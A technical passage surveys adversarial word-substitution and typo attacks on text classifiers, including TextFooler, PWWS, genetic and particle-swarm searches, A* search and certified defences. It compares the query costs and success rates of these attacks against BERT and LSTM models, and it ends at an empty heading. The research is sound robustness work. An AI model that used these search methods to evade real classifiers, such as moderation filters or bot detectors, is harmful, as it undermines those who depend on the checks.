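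Across eight datasets, typos in the words ranked highest by "unknown" replacement cut a recurrent network's accuracy by an average of 63% of its original value. Typos in random words cut it by 7%, and typos in the words with the largest gradients cut it by 16%. Ranking by gradient did badly even though it requires access to the model's weights, perhaps because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to a word's vector, while a typo replaces the whole vector.

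TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces the typos with synonyms and chooses each one by querying the model:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion already changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability.
2. Sort the words by this figure, and drop common function words such as "the" and "when".
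3. For the next word on the list, take up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Discard any with a different part of speech, and any that push the similarity of the whole sentence below a minimum.
4. Run the victim model on each remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, return the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go back to step 3.

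Step 3 compares each candidate sentence with the original in the paper's prose description, but with the text as altered so far in the pseudocode, which would let several small shifts in meaning add up.

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing the same share of words in random order. This lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. Ranking evidently makes a limited number of edits more effective, but they did not test how far accuracy would fall with more edits in random order. On average, TextFooler queried BERT 166 times for a 20-word review, 1,134 times for a 215-word review and 4,403 times for an 885-word news article, or about five to eight queries per word.

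An important word may have no useful synonym, in which case a ranking by deletion wastes effort on it. Ren and colleagues address this with probability weighted word saliency, or PWWS. For each word i, they measure the saliency S_i, which is the fall in the correct label's probability when "unknown" replaces the word, and the gain ΔP_i, which is the fall caused by its best synonym. They then sort the words by

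priority_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i,

where the softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose a text has two words that the attacker can replace. The first has a saliency of 0.4 but its best synonym gains only 0.02, while the second has a saliency of 0.2 and a gain of 0.15. The weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the priorities are 0.011 and 0.068, and the second word goes first. The weights differ little because softmax flattens small differences, so the gain does most of the sorting.

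With the same WordNet synonyms, an attack that ranked words by saliency alone changed 14.4% of the words in film reviews, while PWWS changed 3.8%. The difference was smaller on news articles, where they changed 20.2% and 16.8%.

The other ranking methods are minor variations. Li and colleagues replaced the word with BERT's mask token. An attacker with the weights can rank words by the size of the gradient, which takes a single backward pass instead of one query per word. Yoo and Qi did this to speed up training.

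All these attacks fix the order in which they replace words before making any changes. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, point out that replacing the three top-ranked words may fail where replacing only the first and third would succeed. PWWS can run into this problem because it inserts each synonym it chose at the start, even if earlier edits have made that synonym counterproductive. Yang and colleagues also choose the best substitute for each word in advance, but leave the order open. In each round they try each remaining substitute separately in the current text and keep the best result. The method is a greedy search in which each word has only one possible replacement.

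### Populations and random variation

Ranked greedy search keeps only one candidate text, so it cannot undo a bad first edit. Beam search keeps several candidates, but if each word may change only once, it cannot undo an edit within any of them either. Researchers hoped that random variation would help a search recover from bad edits.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which treats the candidate texts as a population and combines the better ones to make new ones:

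1. Start with 60 copies of the original and mutate each one. A mutation picks a random word, with a preference for words that have many close neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. It takes up to eight neighbours, keeps the four that a language model finds most likely in the context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the target label.
2. Score each text by that probability, and stop if the best one succeeds.
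3. Carry the best text over unchanged. To fill each of the other 59 places, select two parents at random, with chances proportional to their scores.
4. Build a child by crossover: at each position, take the word from either parent with equal chance. Then mutate the child, and return to step 2 once all the places are full. Give up after 20 rounds.

In the earlier example with three words, edits B and C succeed together, but greedy search drops both because A looks better. Suppose one parent contains only B and the other only C. On average, a quarter of their children inherit both edits before mutation. Another quarter inherit neither and lose their parents' progress.

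Alzantot and colleagues say that mutation increases diversity and helps the search explore the space better, and that keeping a population helps it succeed with fewer changes. They compared the algorithm with a search that repeatedly mutates a single text. The single-text search fooled a sentiment classifier on 52% of film reviews and changed 19% of the words, while the population search fooled it on 97% and changed 14.7%. But the single-text search picked words at random, so it was probably weaker than a greedy search that ranks them.

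Zang and colleagues adapted particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995 inspired by flocking birds. It also maintains 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, but stores the highest-scoring version of each one so far, as well as the best version in the whole group. Each text starts with one random replacement and then goes through three steps per round:

1. With probability P₁, the text moves towards its own best version by copying some of that version's words.
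2. With probability P₂, it moves towards the group's best version in the same way.
3. A mutation may replace one word. Its probability is 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words that already differ from the original, so mutation stops once half the words have changed.

P₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search while P₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The texts therefore change separately at first and move toward the group's best version later. The search can also undo an edit, since a stored version may still have the original word at that position.

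A number called the velocity, stored for each position in each text, controls which words the text copies. The update is

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(I₁ + I₂),

and the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so old velocities matter less as the search goes on. I₁ compares the current word with the one in the text's own best version, and I₂ compares it with the one in the group's best. The paper sets each to +1 if the words match and −1 if they differ. Taken literally, this makes a text less likely to copy exactly the words it lacks. With the signs reversed, the formula produces the movement that the paper describes.

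### What each search costs

Ranked greedy search tries each word only once, so by the formula given earlier, its worst-case number of queries grows as W·T, for W words with T substitutes each. Beam search tries all the remaining words again after every edit, so its worst-case number of queries grows as b·W²·T, where b is the beam width. Full greedy search is the case where b is one, so its growth is W²·T.

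The genetic algorithm tries T substitutes at one position for each of p texts in each of g rounds, or g·p·T queries in all. Yoo and colleagues count g·p·W·T queries for particle swarm optimisation, because their mutation step generates every one-word replacement in each text before sampling one. The table shows worst-case query counts for ten substitutes per word, a beam width of eight, and 60 texts over 20 rounds. The figures for the two population methods come from these formulas and leave out queries for the starting population.

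| Search | Growth | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranking | W·T | 220 | 2,200 |
| Yang and colleagues' search | W·T + W²/2 | 390 | 21,900 |
| Greedy | W²·T | 2,100 | 201,000 |
| Beam search, width 8 | b·W²·T | 15,400 | 1,594,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

A successful attack usually stops much earlier. If five edits to the 200-word text are enough, ranked greedy search takes about 250 queries, full greedy search 9,900 and beam search 65,200. PWWS still takes about 2,200, because it tries every synonym of every word before making its first edit.

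The genetic algorithm makes the same number of queries and mutations for a long text as for a short one, but its chance of success may depend on the text's length. If only five of 200 words have much influence on the classifier, and all words are equally likely to mutate, an average of one mutation in 40 changes one of those five.

The number of queries also depends on the implementation. In the original genetic algorithm, a language model narrows each mutation to four substitutes, which lowers the total to about 4,800 queries, not counting the language model's own computation. Zang and colleagues describe their mutation as a random replacement. If it were purely random, the swarm would need one query per text per round, or 1,200 in total.

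### Different searches in different search spaces

Almost every one of these attacks combined its search with its own choice of edits and constraints.

| Attack | Permitted edits | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Typos | Number of character edits | Ranking, then typos |
| Genetic algorithm | Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Fit with context, at most 20–25% of words | Genetic |
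| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, similar names | Same type for names | Ranked greedy |
| TextFooler | Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Ranked greedy |
| Zang and colleagues' attack | HowNet substitutes | Part of speech, at most 25% of words | Particle swarm |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's suggestions | Sentence similarity, share of words | Ranked greedy |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions, also as insertions | Sentence similarity, part of speech for replacements | Ranked greedy |

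Yoo and colleagues criticise Jin and colleagues for comparing TextFooler with the genetic algorithm, because TextFooler filters its texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic algorithm uses a language model. TextAttack advises users not to compare its versions of published attacks directly, for the same reason.

The kinds of changes an attack can make strongly affect its success. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's test of sentence similarity, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack needed a fifth fewer queries. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack reduced BERT's accuracy on such reviews to 44.1% when it could only replace words, and to 19.2% when it could also insert a word next to each replacement. Both versions attacked words in the same order and chose candidates by the same rule.

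When Zang and colleagues loosened the constraints of the genetic attack, its success rate against BERT on short film reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. But the share of successful examples that human judges rated as keeping their original sentiment fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

Ren et al. and Zang et al. each ran some comparisons in which every search used the same substitutes. In one comparison by Zang et al., the same greedy search fooled BERT on 64.6% of short film reviews with WordNet synonyms and on 74.8% with HowNet substitutes. Neither paper included beam search in its comparisons.

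## Exact search, guarantees and bounds, 2018–2020

A beam search can miss an adversarial example that descends from a text it discarded. It can sometimes still reach the example by another route, but only if it kept a text on that route. For example, after discarding B, it can reach BC if it kept C. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the model is robust. A classifier's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robustness, and a better search might find a lower one.

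A search that finds an adversarial example may still miss one that changes the input less. From 2018 on, several groups worked on methods that prove that an attack is optimal or close to it, or that no attack exists.

### A* search for the cheapest example

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, treat an attack as a path through a graph. Each node is an input, and each edge is a permitted edit with a weight, such as one unit per edit or the edit's price in dollars. The attacker wants the path with the lowest total weight from the original to any input that the model gets wrong.

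The search keeps a queue of inputs that it has reached but not yet expanded. It always expands the input v with the lowest value of

g(v) + h(v),

where g(v) is the cost of the cheapest known path to v and h(v) is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h is zero everywhere, this is uniform-cost search, which explores inputs in order of cost. Suppose that each edit costs the same and that a 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word needs five edits. Uniform-cost search must then go through all the texts with four edits or fewer, about 50 million, before it reaches the answer. A* search uses a better estimate to skip most of them. Limiting the queue to b entries turns either method into a beam search.

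A* returns a minimum-cost adversarial example if h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose the search is about to return an example with cost 6 when another has cost 5. Some text on the minimum-cost path to the second example is still in the queue. The cost of reaching that text plus the true remaining cost is 5, and h does not exceed the remaining cost, so the text's value is at most 5. A* would therefore have expanded that text before returning the example with cost 6. The argument fails for beam search, which may have dropped the text from its queue.

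The estimate comes from imagining an attacker who can change the input continuously. For a linear classifier with output z(x) = w·x + b, where the cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the input values, this attacker must pay at least

h(x) = |z(x)| / max|wᵢ|

to reach the decision boundary. Real edits are a subset of continuous changes, so they cannot be cheaper. If z(x) is 3 and the largest weight is 0.5, the remaining cost is at least 6. An edit that switches one input value off and another on costs 2, so the attacker needs at least three such edits.

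Kulynych and colleagues tested the method mainly on a logistic regression that detected Twitter bots from account features with 88% accuracy. None of their tests used text. They divided most features into 20 ranges, and an edit moved one feature to a neighbouring range. On average, 2.2 edits were enough to make a bot pass as human. A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search.

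Multiplying h by a factor ε above 1 makes the search faster and guarantees a result whose cost is at most ε times the minimum. With ε = 5, the running time fell by three orders of magnitude, and every example still had minimal cost. A version that kept only the best-scoring candidate also found minimal-cost examples every time. When the attacker needed the model to be 75% confident in the wrong answer, this version sometimes exceeded the minimum cost, but by no more than 20%. Comparison with the exact search thus mostly confirmed that keeping one candidate was good enough. A linear model favours this result because the effects of changing different features add up.

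Exact search can also show that an attack is impossible. In one test, the attacker could only buy tweets, replies, likes and retweets at market prices. Uniform-cost search found that 30% of the bot accounts had no adversarial version. For the others, the cheapest adversarial version cost $35.70 on average.

For a large transformer, the obstacle is estimating the distance to the decision boundary. Because the model is non-linear, the estimate has to be a proven lower bound, which takes a lot of computation and may be far too low. Even for the bot detector, the shortest real attack was up to 26 times the continuous distance. When Kulynych and colleagues tried two other distance measures, the estimates were small compared with the length of one edit, and A* took as long as uniform-cost search. An attacker can approximate the distance from the gradient, but the approximation may overestimate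 it, which removes the guarantee.

### Diminishing returns

A weaker guarantee is that greedy search comes close to the best score. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers. The problem is easier to approximate if edits have diminishing returns.

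Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set S. This function is monotone: allowing changes to more words never lowers it, since the attacker can leave the extra words alone. It is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T and every word i outside T,

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

In other words, a word adds at least as much to a small set of edits as to a larger set that includes it.

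For a monotone submodular function, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in the score. Suppose the attacker may change k words. At any point in the search, adding all k changes from the best solution would close the remaining gap to that solution's score. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains from these changes add up to at least the gap, so the best of them closes at least 1/k of it, and the next greedy step does at least as well. After k greedy steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

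The earlier example with three words breaks the condition. Edit C raises the score by 0.10 on its own, from 0.10 to 0.20, but by 0.35 after B, from 0.25 to 0.60. If the condition held, the bound would guarantee that two greedy edits achieve at least 75% of the best possible rise of 0.50. Greedy search reached a score of 0.38, a rise of 0.28, which is 56% of the best. Even 75% of the best rise would have given a score of only 0.475, below the 0.5 needed for success, because the bound applies to the score and not to the model's final answer.

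Lei and colleagues give proofs for two kinds of text classifier:

- The first is a simplified convolutional network, in which each filter scans the text and reports its highest response. The windows it scans must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and no replacement may lower a filter's response. A new word then matters only if it beats the highest response so far, which becomes harder as that response rises.
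- The second is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. The recurrent network they attacked in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The proof for the convolutional network holds if each word has one substitute, but the result can fail if a word has several. Suppose three filters contribute 1, 1 and 1.9 to the output when a word activates them. Word 1 has two substitutes, one that activates the first two filters and one that activates the third. Word 2 can activate the first filter and word 3 the second. If only word 1 may change, the best output is 2, and allowing word 3 to change raises it to 2.9, a gain of 0.9. If words 1 and 2 may change, the best output is 2.9, and allowing word 3 to change raises it to 3.9, a gain of 1. The gain grows because word 1 can switch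 to its other substitute once words 2 and 3 activate the first two filters.

The theorems also concern the network's raw output, while most attacks use probabilities. If a raw output rises in equal steps from −4 to −3 to −2, the probability in a two-label classifier rises from 1.8% to 4.7% to 11.9%, so the second step adds more than the first. This violation of submodularity is harmless because the ranking of the texts stays the same. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, found a more serious violation in BERT. One edit multiplied the probability of the wrong label by 1.12 on its own and by 1.18 after another edit. They also tested for submodularity on 300 texts, 100 for each of three classifiers including BERT, and it held for only one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may still be approximately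 submodular, but the 63% bound requires exact submodularity.

Unlike plain greedy search, Lei and colleagues' own attack picks the five words with the largest gradients in each round and tries their replacements in combination. With the same substitutes and a limit of 20% of the words, it fooled a convolutional network on 45.4% of fake-news articles, compared with 28.4% for greedy search, and took less time. Trying combinations can find pairs like B and C. But the network used dropout during the attack, and Lei and colleagues say that this random noise can hide the effect of a single replacement. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much combinations help against a model without such noise.

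### Local search, which can undo edits

Liu and colleagues proposed a search that keeps a single text but can reverse its choices. At each step it tries every way of replacing one more word, restoring one changed word, or exchanging one edit for another. It keeps the change that raises the score most, and stops when the attack succeeds or no change helps. In the three-word example it first moves to A and then to AC, like greedy search. It then exchanges A for B and succeeds with BC, after the same six queries as a beam of width two.

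If the score is submodular, the text at which no change helps has at least a third of the highest possible score, or at least half if some word has more than two substitutes. On its own, even the guarantee of one half cannot ensure that a classifier with two labels changes its answer, because the score is a probability and half of it is at most 0.5. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for scores that aren't submodular. This bound weakens as the violations of submodularity grow, and calculating it exactly requires knowing those violations. They calculated it for one film review in an attack on BERT by scoring every permitted text. The bound was close to 0.5, and the local search came near the true maximum.

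The practical results are stronger than the theory. Local search had a higher success rate than the original search method in 25 of 26 combinations of task and victim model. Against BERT on short film reviews, it succeeded on 92.9% with 614 queries, while TextFooler's ranked greedy search succeeded on 78.6% with 128. On another set of film reviews, it matched particle swarm optimisation (89.6% against 89.4%) with 344 queries instead of 1,642. Human judges found that 78% of local search's examples and 79% of the swarm's kept their original sentiment. A greedy search that could only add edits did consistently worse, so being able to undo edits helped. Liu and colleagues did not compare local search with beam search.

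### Bounding every substitution at once

In 2019, two groups took the opposite approach and tried to prove that no permitted edit changes the model's answer: Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Both used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range containing every value the model could produce under these edits, without examining each edited text individually.

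Suppose the model represents "good" as (0.6, 0.2), and the permitted substitutes are "fine" at (0.4, 0.5) and "decent" at (0.5, 0.1). Whichever word is used, the first number lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. If the next layer adds the two numbers, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges for each later layer are calculated from the previous layer's ranges in the same way. If the bottom of the correct label's final score range is above the top of every other label's range, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the model, even though the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10^31 permitted versions each.

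The ranges are usually too wide because they include points that match no word. In the example, the lowest sum in the ranges is 0.5, at the point (0.4, 0.1), but the lowest sum for a real word is 0.6. If the sum must be above 0.55, all three words pass, yet the method cannot certify the text. A certificate proves that a text is robust, but a text without one may also be robust. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

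A range for each word allows all the words to change at once. To cover all texts with up to δ edits, Huang and colleagues take the vectors of all texts with one edit, move each δ times as far from the original, and use the smallest convex region that contains these moved points and the original. The vector of a text with δ edits at different positions is the average of δ of these moved points, so it lies inside the region.

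Both groups also trained models to have narrow ranges by adding the worst-case loss within the ranges to the ordinary loss. In the table, the attack on long reviews is the genetic algorithm described earlier, and the attack on the other texts is HotFlip. "Certified" accuracy is a lower limit, while "exhaustive" accuracy is exact because Huang and colleagues ran the model on every permitted text.

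| Texts and permitted edits | Training | Accuracy under attack | Checked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reviews, any number of synonyms | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% (certified) |
| | With random synonyms | 35.2% | 0.3% (certified) |
| | With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% (certified) |
| Short reviews, up to 3 synonyms | With HotFlip examples | 76.8% | 74.6% (exhaustive) |
| | With interval bounds | 77.2% | 76.5% (exhaustive) |
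| Short reviews, up to 3 typos | Ordinary | 36.5% | 10.3% (exhaustive) |
| | With HotFlip examples | 74.9% | 25.8% (exhaustive) |
| | With interval bounds | 73.1% | 73.1% (exhaustive) |
| News, up to 2 typos | With HotFlip examples | 85.5% | 81.6% (exhaustive) |
| | With interval bounds | 87.1% | 87.1% (exhaustive) |

The largest gap is for typos in short reviews. After training on HotFlip examples, the model withstood the attack on 74.9% of the reviews but was truly robust on only 25.8%. For about half of all reviews, the attack missed a set of typos that would have succeeded. Compared with ordinary training, HotFlip training raised accuracy under attack by 38 percentage points but true robustness by less than 16, so the model learned to resist the texts HotFlip finds much better than typos in general.

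The size of the search space accounts for part of this. A short review had up to 1.4 million versions with three typos but at most 5,136 with three synonyms, and the gap for synonyms was only about two points. The experiment did not separate the effect of inaccurate gradient estimates from that of discarded candidates, so it is unclear how much a wider beam would have helped.

For the long reviews, even an exhaustive search over the same synonyms could lower the accuracy of the model trained with interval bounds by at most 0.8 points more than the genetic algorithm did. The genetic algorithm either fooled this model by changing a couple of words or failed. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long per pass through the data.

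### What still works for transformers

These results come from small models. Jia and colleagues certified one that uses attention, the operation on which transformers rely. Its accuracy was 73.7% under attack, and its certified accuracy was 72.4%. Depth is harder to handle, because each layer can widen the ranges further. If every layer doubled them, twelve layers would make them 4,096 times as wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this widening prevented interval bounds from giving a usable result for BERT.

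Models that read pieces of words add another difficulty, because a substitute may split into more pieces than the original word and shift the position of everything after it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) says that interval methods do not apply to these models or to models that read characters, but Huang and colleagues' results on typos show that they can apply to character models.

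Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by treating the model as a black box. It runs the model on many random variations of the input and returns the most common answer. *CERT-ED* (2024) creates these variations by deleting tokens at random. Suppose it deletes each token with probability 0.9 and the attacker has substituted three tokens. The probability that all three are deleted is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and in that case the remaining text could equally have come from the original. The attacker can therefore shift any label's share of the votes by at most 27 percentage points. With two labels, a majority above 77% is safe against three substitutions. Seven substitutions could shift the votes by 52 points, so even a unanimous vote gives no certificate.

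A higher deletion rate protects against more edits but leaves the model less text to read. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the rate adaptable. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and replaces random words with similar ones instead of deleting them. In each case, the certificate covers the majority vote, not the original model, and every prediction requires many runs of the model.

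Certificates for arbitrary typos are still weak, even for small models. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained convolutional classifiers whose output can change only by a limited amount with each inserted, deleted or replaced character. The number of edits a prediction can withstand can then be calculated in a single run from the size of the predicted label's lead. On AG News, they certified 38.8% of the articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. Huang and colleagues' figure for two typos was much higher, at 87.1%, but they allowed only one replacement for each character, from a neighbouring key.

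Researchers are still working on tighter bounds for transformers, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026). Such bounds can also make exact search possible. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a branch-and-bound method for attackers who can change a limited number of input values. It splits the set of permitted inputs into subsets that together cover it, so the whole set is safe if every subset is. Unlike beam search, the method discards a subset only after proving that it contains no adversarial example. If the bounds are too loose to prove this, the method keeps splitting, and in the worst case it checks the permitted inputs one by one.

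## The 2020 comparison of search methods on equal terms

Exact search and proofs of robustness rarely work for transformers, so researchers have to compare search methods against them by experiment. By 2020 many papers had reported such experiments, but few had varied only the search method. When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they compared its 99.7% success rate on long film reviews with the 97.0% that Alzantot and colleagues had published for the genetic algorithm. They made the same comparison on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler succeeded 95.8% of the time and the genetic algorithm 70.0%. But the two attacks also had different constraints, which alone could have produced TextFooler's lead.

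Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separated the effect of the search method from that of the constraints. They ran TextFooler's ranked greedy search and the genetic algorithm against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with a stricter set. With TextFooler's constraints, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews and the genetic algorithm on 95.0%. With the stricter set, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic algorithm was therefore more successful, but it needed over 40 times as many queries. Changing the search method changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the constraints changed it by more than 80.

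### Ten searches in the same search spaces

Yoo and colleagues, a group that included three of the same researchers, presented a much larger comparison at a workshop in November 2020. They tested greedy search, beam search with widths of four and eight, the genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimisation, and ranked greedy search with five ways of ordering the words: by deletion, by "unknown" replacement, by the PWWS formula, by the size of the gradient, and at random. Each of the ten ran in three search spaces:

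- neighbours in the counter-fitted word vectors, with a minimum similarity for each pair of words and a minimum BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's embeddings;
- HowNet substitutes, also with a minimum BERTScore;
- WordNet synonyms, with a minimum similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector.

All the minimums were 0.9. Yoo and colleagues chose this strict value because of Morris and colleagues' findings. Each substitute had to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced, each word could change only once, and function words could not change.

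Yoo and colleagues had to correct the two population methods to fit this scheme. The original versions could combine two texts into one that violated the constraints, so they searched a larger space than the other methods. Yoo and colleagues checked every combined text. If one failed, their genetic algorithm tried again up to 20 times, and if none passed, it used one of the parents.

The victim models were BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network. The texts were 1,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, 500 short film reviews from the Movie Reviews dataset, and 1,000 SNLI pairs. The paper reports no results for the LSTM on SNLI, so there are five combinations of model and dataset, or 15 cases across the three search spaces.

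### The price of a higher success rate

The first table shows the results for BERT on Yelp with word-vector substitutes. Query counts are averages over successful attacks, with no limit on the number of queries. The last column gives the rise in queries divided by the rise in success rate, both measured from the row above.

| Search | Success rate | Queries | Extra queries per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
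| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | – |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 110 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 820 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3,800 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 3,300 |

Each step up to width eight takes far more queries per point of success rate than the one before. Doubling the width from four to eight takes the most per point of any step in the table, slightly more than going on to the particle swarm. Out of 1,000 reviews, width eight breaks seven more than width four, and its successful attacks take about 1.17 million more queries, or about 167,000 for each additional review. Going from deletion ranking to greedy search takes about 4,400 more queries for each additional review.

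On short texts, all the searches are cheaper. These are the results for BERT on Movie Reviews with HowNet substitutes:

| Search | Success rate | Queries | Extra queries per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 53.6% | 59 | – |
| Greedy | 78.6% | 214 | 6 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 80.6% | 392 | 90 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 81.2% | 632 | 400 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 1,200 |

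The 25-point jump from deletion ranking to greedy search is the largest in the study, and two features of the published pseudocode may explain part of it. The ranked search ends when it reaches a word with no permitted substitute. It also inserts the best substitute for each word even if it lowers the score. Greedy search skips words without substitutes and leaves harmful replacements until last. PWWS, whose ranking also considers each word's best synonym, reached 73.6% in the same case.

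Averaged over all 15 cases, greedy search's success rate was 5.3 percentage points higher than deletion ranking's. Widening the beam to eight added another 2.1 points, of which 1.6 came from going from one candidate to four. The largest gain from width was 6.4 points, for BERT on Movie Reviews with WordNet synonyms. Particle swarm optimisation beat width eight by 1.2 points on average and used 6.3 times as many queries, with one extreme case excluded. Nearly all of its advantage came from Yelp, where its lead averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the short texts.

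The choice of substitutes affected the success rate more than the choice of search method did. Against BERT on Yelp, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with substitutes from word vectors, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. Even a search that took the words in random order succeeded on 72.3% with HowNet, far more than the particle swarm did with word vectors.

### Fewer edits

Beam search also changed the fewest words. For BERT on Yelp with word vectors, beam search at width eight changed 3.20% of the words, compared with 3.41% for greedy search, 6.61% for the particle swarm and 6.85% for deletion ranking. In a 150-word review, that is about five words for beam search or greedy search and ten for the other two. By automatic measures, texts with fewer changes generally stayed closer to the original in meaning and fluency. Perplexity rose by 20% with beam search at width eight,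 22% with greedy search and 47% with deletion ranking.

The order in which each search tries its candidates explains these differences. Beam search tries all single edits before any pair, while ranked greedy search picks a substitute for the top-ranked word before trying the other words. If the attack has not succeeded, that edit stays in the text, even when a single edit to a lower-ranked word would have been enough. Particle swarm search can copy several words at once from a better text into another, and it accepts the first success no matter how many words have changed.

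Greedy search also tries all the single edits first, so it shares most of this advantage. If one edit is enough, greedy search and a beam of width eight find the same text. If greedy search succeeds with two edits, no single edit was enough, so a wider beam also needs at least two. A wider beam can therefore save edits only on texts where greedy search needs at least three, or fails. Short film reviews offer little opportunity to save edits this way. Against the LSTM with word vectors, searches with widths of one, four and eight all changed 7.19% of the words, or between one and two words in a 20-word review.

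### Comparing quality on the same texts

Yoo and colleagues computed these averages only over texts that all ten searches had broken. Otherwise, a better search can look worse because it also breaks harder texts, which need more edits.

*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this selection effect can be. Its attack fits a statistical model to the scores of past queries and uses it to choose the next ones. Like *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), the paper compares its attack with each rival in the rival's own search space. Against BERT on news articles with WordNet synonyms, PWWS broke 267 texts and the new attack broke 363. Over each method's own successes, PWWS changed 18.3% of the words and the new attack changed 17.8%. Over the 262 texts that both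 broke, PWWS changed 17.8% and the new attack changed 14.0%. The 101 texts that only the new attack broke therefore required changes to about 28% of their words on average.

The shared set cannot be larger than the set that the weakest search broke, which for BERT on Yelp with word vectors was 29.9% of the reviews. These are mostly easy texts, on which a wider beam can save the fewest edits. In the earlier experiment with HotFlip on abusive comments, almost all the edits that a wider beam saved were in the hardest 15% of texts. Yoo and colleagues' averages therefore probably understate how many edits a wide beam saves on difficult inputs.

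Their query counts have the opposite problem, because they cover only each search's own successes. Part of the rise from 810 queries for greedy search to 5,546 for width eight comes from harder texts that only the wider beam could break. The counts also leave out failed attacks, in which a beam search continues until it has no word left to change. More than half the attacks on BERT in the Yelp table failed, so an attacker who ran them all to the end would need many more queries than the table shows.

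### Success with a limited number of queries

An attacker who pays for each query may have to stop long before a search finishes. Yoo and colleagues therefore also measured success under a range of query limits, up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the shorter texts. On Yelp and Movie Reviews, the ranking methods had the highest success rates when the limit was relatively low. Greedy search and beam search overtook them as the limit rose, and the two population methods lagged behind.

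Ranked search's early lead follows from the formulas for query counts. In a 200-word text with ten substitutes per word, greedy search uses 2,000 queries before it makes its first edit. A ranked search uses 200 queries for the ranking and can then try replacements for 180 words with the remaining 1,800. If the limit is 2,000 queries, greedy search can succeed only on texts where a single edit fools the model.

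At the smallest query limits, the random and gradient rankings did better than deletion and "unknown" replacement because they don't use a query on each word to rank it. The random ranking soon fell behind as the limit rose. The gradient ranking requires the model's weights, but it offered little advantage once the attacker had more queries. Deletion and "unknown" replacement did as well as the gradient ranking or better in 12 of the 15 cases.

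SNLI was an exception to the ranking methods' early lead. With word vectors, greedy search needed seven queries per success against BERT, while deletion ranking needed 22 and succeeded slightly less often. SNLI sentences are short, and the strict constraints leave few substitutes. If a 20-word text has only five permitted edits, greedy search can try them all in five queries, while a ranked search uses up to 20 queries ranking the words before it tries any edit.

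### Which search to use

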